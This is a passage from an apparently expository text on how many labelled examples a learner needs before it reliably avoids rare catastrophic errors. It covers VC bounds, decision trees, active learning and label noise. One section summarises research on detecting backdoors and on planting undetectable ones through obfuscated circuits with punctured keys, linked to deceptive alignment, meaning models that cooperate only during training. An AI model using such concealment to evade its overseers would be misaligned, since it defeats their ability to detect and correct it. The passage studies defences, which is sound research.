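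Blumer and colleagues showed in this way that any consistent learner succeeds with the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. In the running example that is 189 billion examples, and log₂(13/ε) accounts for a factor of 24.

### Removing the logarithm by voting

The logarithm reflects examples that some learners actually need, not just a weakness of the proof. For example, a plant might have slightly under a billion equally likely alarm states, and sealing is safe in all of them. The class contains every policy that vents in at most 1,000 states, so d = 1,000. A learner that merely fits its examples may vent in any 1,000 states it has not seen. If it does, its catastrophe rate stays just above one in a million until fewer than 1,000 states remain unseen. That takes about 14 billion random examples, because most of the later ones repeat states the learner has already seen.

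Three such learners can instead be trained on separate sets of two billion examples and decide by majority vote. Any given state is missing from one learner's examples with probability e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%. The first learner vents in 1,000 states, and on average only about 135 of these are also missing from the second learner's examples. The majority vents only where at least two learners do. There are three pairs of learners, so this happens on average in at most about 400 states, and the expected catastrophe rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Six billion labels in total are enough, and the saving in labels grows as ε gets smaller.

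Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that this scheme works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every input distribution. Its sample complexity is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, which matches the lower bound.

The first learner to reach that order was more complicated. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, built on earlier work by Hans Simon and took a vote among policies trained on many overlapping subsets of the examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, then showed that bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, does equally well. Bagging draws random resamples of the training data, trains one policy on each and takes a majority vote. With ten billion examples, Hanneke's method needs about 80 million subsets, while Larsen's theorem requires about 480 resamples.

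These results settle the order of the sample complexity in the realizable case. However, the majority vote of several policies may not belong to the hypothesis class, and for some classes, as Larsen notes, every learner that must return a member of the class needs the extra factor of ln(1/ε). An operator who insists on a policy of a particular form, such as a single readable rule, may therefore need more labels.

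### The constants

A bound of the best order can still give a larger count if its constant is large. Hanneke's proof has a constant of 1,800, which makes the count in the running example 1.8 trillion, nearly ten times the count from the older bound, which includes a logarithm. With these constants, Hanneke's bound is smaller only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem has a constant of ten million, which gives a count of about ten quadrillion. Both proofs were meant to establish the order, and their counts are unsuitable for setting a labelling budget.

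Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) prove a much better bound in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*. They combine predictors trained on successively longer stretches of the data and show that 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. The table compares this with the best of the lower bounds above and with the zero-failure test, using δ = 5% throughout.

| VC dimension d | Target rate ε | Labels to test | Labels to learn, at least | Labels to learn, enough |
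|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 million | 130 million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 83 million | 9.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 83 billion | 9.6 trillion |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 8.3 billion | 970 billion |

For d = 1,000, the two learning columns differ by a factor of more than 100. The difference nearly disappears if the goal is only that the *expected* catastrophe rate, averaged over the draw of examples, is at most ε. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an expected error of at most d/n after n examples. Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (2001) that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor that tends to 1. In the worst case, an expected rate of one in a million therefore takes about a billion labels when d = 1,000. This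 guarantee is weaker than the PAC one, because the average can meet the target even if an unlucky draw leaves the policy well above it.

### The assumptions behind the lower bound

The lower bound is for the worst case over input distributions. The difficult distribution in the proof depends on ε, and Devroye and Lugosi point out that the one in their proof changes with the number of examples. If the 999 rare states and their probabilities stay fixed while the examples accumulate, the learner eventually sees them all and the catastrophe rate falls exponentially. A learner may therefore need fewer labels if there is good reason to assume a favourable distribution.

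The bound is also a worst case over the functions in the class, but the proof averages over all 2^(d−1) ways of assigning safe actions to the rare states, so a typical assignment is hard to learn, not just an unusual one. It is hard because knowing the safe action in one rare state doesn't help predict the safe action in another. Real alarm states are usually more closely related. An engineer who knows that high pressure always requires venting can rule out most of the assignments before seeing any labels, and the remaining class has a smaller d.

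The learner needs 31 million labels to see about 250 rare states because the examples are random. If it knew which states were possible and could choose which inputs to have labelled, it could ask about each rare state once and finish after 999 labels. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to a learner that can construct its own inputs, like the one in Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes.

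Each label provides one bit of information, because it reveals only which of two actions is safe in one state. A supervisor who explained *why* venting was dangerous might show which action is safe in hundreds of states at once. A policy that writes text or code has far more than two possible outputs. When exactly one output is right, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension replaces d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound of order ℓ(d′ + ln(1/δ))/ε for a learner that may name ℓ candidate outputs, where d′ is the version of this dimension for lists of length ℓ. For the common case where many outputs are acceptable, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an upper bound of order d/ε times a logarithm, with yet another dimension as d. In both settings, the known guarantees require a number of examples that grows at least in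 proportion to 1/ε.

The controller also has no option to shut the plant down safely. If it could do so in any state it had not seen before, it would never cause an explosion, and the question would become how often it shuts down. The proof also assumes the realizable case, in which some policy in the class is perfectly safe. Without that assumption, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes this faster growth and cites the 1989 result as the standard lower bound for the realizable case.

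Limiting computing time can increase the number of labels needed. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of a rule that answers yes if any of k combinations of conditions holds, where the conditions come from a list of n yes-or-no features. With k fixed, d is proportional to n, but the best fast algorithm they knew of needed a number of examples proportional to n^k. With 100 features and three combinations, the difference is a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

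### Large neural networks

For a modern network, d is very large. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) studies a version of the network behind today's language models in which each attention step makes an all-or-nothing choice of what to read. Its VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log(TW), where W is the number of adjustable parameters, L the number of layers and T the length of the input. For a billion parameters, 30 layers and inputs of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), this is about a trillion, ignoring the constant. If d were a trillion, Devroye and Lugosi's bound would require about 83 quadrillion labels for a target of one in a million.

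Such estimates also depend on how one models the network. In the formula above, d grows only logarithmically with input length. For a different idealized model, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) finds that d grows at least linearly with input length and at most as its fourth power.

More importantly, VC dimension is a poor predictor of how large networks perform on fresh data. Ben-David and colleagues cite the finding that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. A network that can fit every labelling of its m training inputs has a VC dimension d of at least m, so no bound based on d alone can guarantee a small error rate after m examples. Yet such networks often do well on fresh data. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), bounds based on VC dimension and similar measures are vacuous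 at practical scale. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) adds that language models don't overfit massively, although these measures imply that they should.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that finite VC dimension exactly characterizes what a learner can learn under *every* distribution, but that worst-case bounds do not explain why large networks succeed on natural data. Natural data have structure, and training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. So a VC dimension of a trillion doesn't prove that a particular network needs quadrillions of labels.

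Good performance on fresh data is equally weak evidence that a network has learned to avoid rare catastrophes. The plant controller trained on 31 million examples chooses the wrong action in about 400 rare states but is right on 99.9997% of inputs, so it would have a 97% chance of a perfect score on a benchmark of 10,000 random inputs. A large network can therefore generalize well, as researchers usually measure it, and still fail in the way the lower bound describes.

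For a neural policy, it makes more sense to count unrelated rare situations than to calculate d from the number of parameters. In the proof, d − 1 is the number of rare inputs whose safe actions the learner cannot infer from other labels. If an engineer can identify k such situations, equally likely and with a total probability of 8ε, then by the same argument the learner needs at least k/(32ε) random examples. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this minimum is 310 million for 10,000 situations and 1.6 million, less than the confidence term, for 50. If the situations have a total probability below ε, they impose no minimum, because a policy that failed in every one of them would still meet the target.

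The hard part is judging which situations are unrelated *for the network*, because it might transfer what it has learned about one kind of dangerous request to another that looks different to a person, or fail to transfer it between two that look alike. The confidence term applies whenever two candidate policies fit all the information available to the learner and differ on a single rare input whose probability is just above ε, so it doesn't depend on this judgement.

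## Working the count for decision trees

We can calculate both the VC dimension and the number of unrelated rare situations for a decision tree, though both are hard to determine for a neural network. A decision tree takes an input with n yes-or-no features and tests one feature at a time, with each answer determining which feature it tests next. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves. People can read a small tree from top to bottom, so trees are attractive for policies that someone has to approve.

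### Size, depth and VC dimension

Decision trees with s leaves can produce every pattern of yes and no on any s distinct inputs. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) gives a short proof by induction. Any two distinct inputs differ in some feature, so testing that feature splits the set into two smaller sets. Repeating this gives each input its own leaf, which can hold either answer. The VC dimension d is therefore at least s.

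Counting trees gives an upper bound. A tree with s leaves has s − 1 tests, so it has at most 4^(s−1) possible shapes, n^(s−1) ways to assign features to the tests and 2^s ways to fill the leaves. A class that produces all 2^d patterns on d inputs must contain at least 2^d functions, so d ≤ (s − 1)(log₂ n + 3) + 1, which is of order s log n.

The factor log n arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. According to *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022), a two-leaf tree that tests one of 100 features already has d = 7.

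If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf's depth determines how rare it is. Each test of a new feature sends half of the remaining inputs each way, so an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k), which is just under one in a million at depth 20. Real features are seldom so evenly balanced, and a very short path can also lead to a rare leaf. For example, if three independent conditions each hold one time in a hundred, all three hold for only one input in a million.

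### A rare region behind 17 tests

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and must decide whether to restart a service now or wait. Its operators know that restarting is safe on nearly all inputs. The exceptions lie in a region at the end of a path of 17 tests, such as whether the machine holds customer data and whether its last backup failed. Ten more binary features divide the region into 2^10 = 1,024 cells. In each cell, one action is safe and the other destroys data, and knowing the safe action in one cell doesn't help predict it in another.

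With uniform inputs, the region has probability 2^(−17), about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. A learner that sees h random inputs from the region misses any given cell with probability about e^(−h/1024), so it needs 1,024 × ln 2 ≈ 710 such inputs to see half the cells. Only one random input in 131,072 falls in the region, so this takes about 93 million random examples. The learner then has to guess in the other 512 cells and is wrong in about 256 of them, for a catastrophe rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Reducing the average rate to one in a million takes 180 million examples.

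The learner needs far fewer labels if it knows the path and can draw inputs from inside the region, because every input it labels then falls in the region. If it can construct an input for any particular cell, it also avoids labelling the same cell twice.

| What the learner can do | Labels to see half the cells | Labels for an average rate of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Draw random inputs from everywhere | 93 million | 180 million |
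| Draw random inputs inside the region | 710 | 1,371 |
| Construct an input for any cell | 512 | 756 |

The learner in the first row is given the region's location and its division into cells. Another learner might be told only that some tree of this size is correct. The tree has 1,041 leaves, one for each cell and one for each of the 17 points where an input can leave the path. With 100 features, d lies between 1,041 and about 10,000. The number of such trees, M, is at most 2 × 800^1040, so the formula for finite classes, ln(M/δ)/ε, applies. With ε at one in a million and δ at 5%, about 7 billion random labels are enough for *any* tree of this size that fits them all. Without the path, the learner thus needs at most about 40 times as many random labels. Having the path helps far more when the learner can also choose its inputs.

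Because the region and its cells stay fixed, lowering the average rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ takes only 4.4 times as many random examples, or about 800 million in total. The worst-case bounds grow a hundredfold for the same reduction.

### When labels are plentiful and computing time is not

Seven billion labels determine a good tree, but the learner still has to find it. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes the direct method of drawing enough examples and then using dynamic programming to find a tree of size s that fits them. With n features, the number of examples grows only as s log n, but the running time is 2^O(n). A program of this kind finds the smallest fitting tree for every way of fixing some of the features. Each feature can be fixed at yes, fixed at no or left open, so there are 3^n combinations, or about 5 × 10^47 for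 100 features.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published a much faster algorithm in 1989. At every test in a tree, one of the two subtrees has at most half of the leaves, so the algorithm can try each feature as the first test and, on one side, search only for a tree of half the size. The size can halve only log₂ s times, so the running time is n^O(log s). For the server example, this is about 10^20 steps if we ignore constants.

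*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes the method as an exhaustive search over trees of small rank. A tree's rank is the depth of the largest complete binary tree that fits inside it, and the server tree has rank 10. Searching by rank is faster but allows a much larger class of trees, because a tree of rank 10 can have an enormous number of leaves. By a formula Simon proved in 1991, the trees of rank at most 10 on 100 features have a VC dimension of about 19 trillion. That is nearly two billion times the upper bound for trees with 1,041 leaves, and any label count calculated from the VC dimension rises in proportion.

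The tree that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm returns can also have as many as n^O(log s) leaves, too many for anyone to read. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls a learner proper if it always returns a member of the class it is learning, so a strictly proper learner for trees of size s must return a tree with at most s leaves.

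The obstacle remains even when the learner may return any function, not just a tree. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proves a lower bound on the running time of such learners. The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography, is hard. The problem is to distinguish slightly noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from purely random numbers. If no algorithm can do this in 2^o(k) time, where k is the number of unknowns, then no learner can handle trees with up to n leaves in n^o(log n/(log log n)²) time. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes n^O(log n), so under this assumption it is close to the best possible for random examples from an arbitrary distribution. The lower bound holds even when the learner may be wrong on 10% of inputs.

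Koch and colleagues prove that strictly proper learning of trees remains NP-hard even with queries, which let the learner ask for the label of any input it chooses and make many learning problems easier. This again holds even if the learner may make a constant rate of errors. They start from a graph and define a function that outputs yes exactly when the features set to yes are the two ends of an edge. The smallest tree that computes this function is small if a few vertices together touch every edge, and large if every such set of vertices is large. The proof uses an enlarged version of the function to make the difference in size big enough. A fast learner would therefore solve the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

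The proof still works if the learner receives a complete description of the function and the input distribution, so finding a smallest tree is hard even when no information is missing. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that the problem remains hard even if the tree is allowed to be any constant factor larger than necessary. These two results matter to an operator who insists on a compact, readable tree, but they don't rule out fast learners that return some other kind of policy.

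### Fast algorithms for uniform inputs

Learning becomes much faster when the learner can make queries and the inputs are uniformly distributed. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, credit Kushilevitz and Mansour with a polynomial-time algorithm for this setting. The algorithm returns the sign of a weighted sum of parities rather than a tree. A parity records whether an odd number of certain features are yes.

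The algorithm works because a tree with s leaves equals a weighted sum of parities, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s. Dropping every weight below ε/s changes the answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the learner needs to find only the larger weights. This greatly reduces the work at everyday error rates. For the server tree and a target of one in a million, however, the cut-off is about 10⁻⁹, and measuring even one weight of that size by averaging labels takes about 10¹⁸ labels, far more than the 180 million random examples in the table. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial includes a power of 1/ε, which can be enormous at such targets.

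Blanc and colleagues' algorithm returns a decision tree. Practical programs usually build a tree from the top down, choosing the feature that seems most informative at each step. Blanc and colleagues measure how informative a feature is by its influence, the probability that replacing its value with a random one changes the output. Always choosing the most influential feature can produce a tree with about s^(log s) leaves, so their algorithm tries several highly influential features at each step and keeps the best result. They prove that some tree of size s makes few errors and tests an influential feature at every node. When s is polynomial in n and the error rate isn't too small, the algorithm runs in n^O(log log n) time.

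That condition on the error rate matters here because removing all tests with influence below τ can add errors on a fraction τ log s of inputs. A target of one in a million therefore requires τ to be about 10⁻⁷. The algorithm then has to consider up to (log s)/τ features at each step, which is 100 million, so it can't exclude any when there are only 100. The algorithm is fast because it ignores features that rarely affect the output, but a rare catastrophe may depend on those features. In *Open Problem*, a follow-up note from 2022, the same researchers ask for a proper algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

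### Why queries cannot find an isolated leaf

In the table, choosing inputs reduces the number of labels from 180 million to 756, but only because the region's location is known. Suppose instead that catastrophes occur in a single unknown leaf at depth 17, and that the learner can request a label for any input.

Until one of its inputs falls in that leaf, every label comes back harmless, so the learner gains nothing from adapting its questions to earlier answers and could just as well choose all its inputs in advance. If the leaf's 17 answers are equally likely to be yes or no, each input has a 1 in 131,072 chance of being in the leaf. For a 95% chance of finding the leaf, the learner needs at least 125,000 inputs, even if it knows which 17 features matter. With random examples, it would need about 393,000. Choosing inputs therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of only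 about three, and that number still grows in inverse proportion to the leaf's probability.

Once the learner has one catastrophic input, it can change one feature at a time and ask for a label after each change. If the label changes to harmless, the path to the catastrophic leaf tests that feature. With 100 features, 100 more labels identify all 17 tests on the path. An accident report can provide the first input, and a specification that lists dangerous conditions can provide the whole path.

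*On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) gives an algorithm for uniformly distributed inputs that queries the labels of O(s log n) chosen inputs but still draws s/ε random examples, up to logarithmic factors. For the server tree, that is on the order of a billion random examples.

### Active learning with a pool of inputs

A learner can also start with a large pool of unlabelled inputs and choose which to have labelled, which is called active learning. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) prove the first explicit bound on the number of labels active learning needs for decision trees. In their setting, features can take whole-number values up to some limit, and each test compares a feature with a threshold.

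The bound depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ, which is defined using a tree and all the trees that differ from it on less than a fraction r of the pool. An input is disputed if at least two of these trees disagree on it, and θ is the largest possible ratio of the disputed fraction of the pool to r. Once a learner has narrowed its candidates to similar trees, a small θ means that few disputed inputs are left to label, whereas a large θ means that the whole pool can still be in dispute even if the trees are nearly identical.

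Soltani Moakhar and colleagues assume that no path tests the same feature twice and that the pool is a complete grid containing every combination of feature values. Under these assumptions, θ is at most of order (ln N)^k for a pool of N inputs and trees of height at most k. They also prove a lower bound of order (ln N)^(k−1), with a constant that depends on k and the number of features.

θ can be much larger if either assumption fails. If paths can test a feature twice, a tree can pick out a single value of that feature, and θ grows at least as fast as N^(1/n), where n is the number of features. If the pool lies along a diagonal line instead of filling a grid, a tree can isolate any single input, and θ grows in proportion to N.

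The learner also aims for an error close to the best tree's, rather than a fixed catastrophe rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a tree whose error on the pool is at most 1 + γ times that of the best tree, where γ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If some tree makes no errors on the pool, the returned tree must make none either. If the best tree still makes too many catastrophic errors, getting within 1% of its error does not make them rare enough.

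The number of labels is polylogarithmic in N, meaning it grows as a power of ln N. But that power is at least 2k + 2, so the bound rises steeply with height. For example, eight features with ten values each make a grid of 100 million inputs. With δ set to 5% and hidden constants ignored, the first term of the bound is about 1.1 million labels for trees with a single test. For trees of height two, it is 1.4 billion, 14 times the size of the grid, so labelling every input would take fewer labels.

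The server tree has height 27. For each leaf position at that depth, some tree differs from the always-no tree only at that leaf, which contains one input in 134 million. For every input, one of these trees disagrees with the always-no tree, so θ is at least about 134 million. The general bound of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues grows as θ², which is at least about 2 × 10^16. Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels needed for very shallow trees on regular data, but this theorem guarantees no such reduction for a catastrophe at the end of a long path.

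### Recognising an inserted special case

A defender who can't find a rare failure in advance might still recognise it when the triggering input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility for backdoors, changes that make a function behave differently on a secret input called the trigger. Earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender a particular input to judge, in the following game:

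- The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from a known class.
- Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
- The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
- With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and the trigger, and must decide which.

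The defender has a full description of the function it receives and can run that function on any number of random inputs. If f is safe and every change is catastrophic, ε is the highest catastrophe rate the attacker can introduce.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1 − Θ(dε) and one half. It can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, written ε = o(1/d). A smaller ε makes learning harder but makes this task easier, because a very rare special case is unusual for a function from a class with small d, and the defender can use this.

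The proof turns a learning algorithm into a detector. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the results to predict the function's output on the input in question. It repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and flags the input in question if most predictions differ from the actual output.

Each prediction can go wrong in two ways. One of the random inputs may fall where f\* differs from f, but with so few inputs, the chance is at most one in five, and over many repetitions this almost never spoils a quarter of the votes. The prediction may also be wrong even when all the data match f, but with the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth algorithm, the chance of this is below 5dε. Adding the probabilities of the ways the vote can fail gives a total of at most 15dε.

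For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. Each prediction uses 200,000 examples, and about 1,400 repetitions make the remaining error from spoiled votes negligible. This requires about 280 million runs of the suspect function, but no person has to label them, because the defender only needs to know what the function does, not whether it is safe. However, the prediction algorithm takes exponential time. A class with an efficient PAC learner also has an efficient detector, but some artificial classes have an efficient detector and no efficient PAC learner.

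No detector can do much better, for the same reason that the general lower bound holds. The attacker again uses d − 1 rare inputs with random labels, but each input now occurs with probability ε. Changing the label of one rare input gives an equally likely pattern, so the defender can only guess when a rare input arrives, and it loses with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2.

### The random-trigger assumption

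The attacker doesn't choose the trigger and must choose f before seeing it. Without this restriction, detection can be impossible even when d = 1. Christiano and colleagues consider the class of functions that answer yes on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that answers yes only on x\*, and an f\* that answers yes only on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that answers yes at one random point, along with an unrelated random input, so it could do no better than guess at random.

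The voting proof also requires the trigger to be drawn from D, because the learning algorithm's error rate is an average over inputs from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the algorithm is likely to get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. The cooperative model corresponds to f and the deceptive one to f\*. They consider the analogy flawed because their backdoor trigger is random. In a deceptive model, the network's architecture and training data determine which inputs set off the bad behaviour, so these inputs may not resemble random ones. They also find a defence based on learning unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model.

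### Checking the depth of a leaf

For trees with uniform inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a detector that uses no examples. It follows the input down the tree, counts the distinct features tested, and flags the input if the leaf's probability, 2^(−depth), is at most δ/s. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

False alarms are rare because a tree has only s leaves, so if each suspicious leaf has probability at most δ/s, all of them together have probability at most δ. The trigger x\* reaches one leaf in f and one in f\*, and the two functions disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. The probability of such an input is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities, and by the rules of the game it is at most ε. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², so at least one of the leaves must be deep, with probability below δ/s. Since the trigger is random, its leaf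 in f is probably shallow, so the deep leaf is probably the one in f\*, where the check catches it.

For trees of the server tree's size and δ = 5%, the check flags every leaf at depth 15 or more. Its guarantee covers special cases that affect fewer than about 2.3 inputs in a billion. Voting can handle special cases about 140 times as common with the same δ, even if d is 10,000, but it takes far more computation.

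The check would flag one random input in 16,384 on a correct version of the server tree. One in eight of the flagged inputs would come from the dangerous region. The check would flag every input from that region, even though the tree handles it properly, because it detects unusual treatment whether or not the treatment is harmful.

More seriously, the check can't detect a special case that the policy lacks. A learner that has never seen the dangerous region might return a tree with a shallow leaf there that always restarts the service. This tree would destroy data in about half of the cells, but the check would raise no alarm because the input never reaches a deep leaf. Detecting inserted exceptions therefore doesn't replace the labels needed to learn which exceptions a safe policy must contain.

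### Why the defence fails for general circuits

The depth check works because a tree's structure shows how rare each case is. Slightly more general functions can hide this. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that is triggered by only one of its 2^n possible inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the formula still receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight. A detector that looks for unusual activity at individual gates would find nothing, although rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the trigger.

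No efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. This holds even if the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2^n inputs. The VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles circuits so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with identical behaviour. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

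The attacker scrambles a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its secret key. To insert the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works for every input except x\*, and writes the opposite of the correct output at x\* directly into the circuit. Once the circuit is scrambled, the defender can't tell that it treats x\* separately. Even someone who extracted the punctured key couldn't tell whether the stored output was right, because the correct output looks random without the full key.

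Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. They suggest that a developer's training data and record of the whole training process might similarly be enough to expose a trigger in a trained model.

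## Allowing for wrong labels and imperfect policies

The learning bounds so far assume that every label is correct and that some policy in the hypothesis class makes no errors. The second assumption fails when the class is too simple, or when a policy can't observe something that affects whether an action is safe. Suppose the controller at the chemical plant receives only the alarms, and venting is also dangerous whenever someone is working on the roof. Even the best policy will then sometimes vent while someone is there.

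### When the best policy still causes catastrophes

Let L\* be the lowest error rate of any policy in the class, and assume again that every error is a catastrophe. The learner can only aim for a rate of L\* + ε, so in this subsection ε is the allowed excess over L\*, not the target rate. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner that needs, up to a constant factor,

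(d + ln(1/δ)) × (L\*/ε² + 1/ε)

random examples. A lower bound of the same order, based on work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, rules out anything better in the worst case. If we leave out δ, the count is of order d·L\*/ε² + d/ε. The d/ε term is the realizable bound, and it dominates when L\* is smaller than ε, so the count is then linear in 1/ε. When L\* is fixed and much larger than ε, the count is quadratic in 1/ε.

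The table uses d = 1,000 and an excess of one in a million, and ignores constants.

| Best achievable rate L\* | Labels | Catastrophe rate of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1 trillion | 1.001 × 10⁻³ |

The extra labels are needed to overcome chance variation. Suppose two policies fail on different inputs, one at a rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.001001. Over a billion examples, the better policy will make about 1,000,000 errors and the worse one about 1,001,000, but chance alone shifts each count by about 1,000. A billion examples are therefore barely enough to compare two policies. The factor d arises because the learner has to make about d such comparisons. Even for a class with d = 2, Devroye and Lugosi prove that at least (L\*/4ε²) ln(1/(4δ)) labels are needed, which is 400 million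 for these rates and δ = 5%.

Even with the trillion labels in the last row, the policy causes a catastrophe once in a thousand inputs, and no further labels can bring the rate below that. An operator with a fixed target rate t needs L\* to be below t, which leaves an allowed excess of t − L\*. Substituting this for ε turns the bound into d·t/(t − L\*)². If L\* is half the target, the label count is four times as large as in the realizable case, and if L\* is 90% of the target, it is 100 times as large.

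Choosing a richer class or giving the policy more information can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, although both tend to raise d. Reducing L\* from 90% to 50% of the target cuts that number by a factor of 25 for a fixed d, so it saves labels overall unless d rises by more than that factor.

As with other optimal learners, the constants are far too large for estimating how many examples are needed. The theorem by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy has a constant of 200 million in its bound on the error rate. A learner that picks the policy with the fewest errors on its examples comes close to the same order, with a known bound about seven times as large when L\* is 0.001.

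### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose again that the class contains a perfectly safe policy and that ε is the target rate, but that some labels are wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the standard models of label noise. The mildest is random classification noise, which flips each label independently with probability η below one half. A reviewer who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes errors of roughly this kind.

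Random flips take fairly few extra examples to overcome. When two policies disagree on a set of inputs that has probability ε, one correct label from that set shows which policy is right. If labels are flipped at random with probability η, each label from the set supports the wrong policy with probability η, so the learner needs on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² of them to tell which policy is right. A random example falls in the set with probability ε, so this takes about 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples.

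With randomly flipped labels, the number of labelled examples needed stays linear in 1/ε because a wrong label where the two policies agree counts as an error for both and doesn't affect the comparison. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives this as the reason that random flips are much easier to handle than a class without a perfect policy, even though in both cases every policy disagrees with some of the labels.

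A bound in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) shows why the factor 1 − 2η is squared. For a class of M policies, the bound requires on the order of ln(M/δ)/(ε′(1 − 2η)) examples, where ε′ is the excess error measured on the *noisy* labels. A policy with a true error rate of ε has an excess error of (1 − 2η)ε on those labels, and substituting this for ε′ puts a second factor of 1 − 2η in the denominator.

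If reviewers get 10% of labels wrong, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many labelled examples as it would with perfect labels. At 20% the factor is 2.8, at 40% it is 25, and at 49% it is 2,500. If reviewers make errors independently, the operator can reduce the error rate η by having several of them label each input and taking the majority label. This doesn't help when reviewers tend to get the same inputs wrong.

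### Errors placed by an adversary

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study the worst case, where an adversary has probability η of replacing each example with any input and label it chooses. The adversary knows the correct policy, the input distribution and everything the learner has done so far. They prove that once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε, however many examples it receives and however long it computes.

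Kearns and Li use separate sources of positive and negative examples, but the argument is simpler with one source. Suppose two policies for the plant agree on a common alarm state and disagree on a rare one that has probability ε:

- If venting is the safe action in the rare state, a fraction (1 − η)ε of the examples show that state with the correct label, "vent". The adversary uses all its examples to show the same state with the label "seal", and these make up a fraction η.
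- If sealing is safe, the adversary does the reverse.
- When η = (1 − η)ε, which is the same as η = ε/(1 + ε), each label appears equally often in both cases. The learner sees the same data whichever action is safe, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess gives a catastrophe rate of ε.

An adversary with a higher η can produce the same data by leaving some of the examples it could corrupt unchanged. Drawing more examples doesn't help the learner, because the number of corrupted examples grows in proportion.

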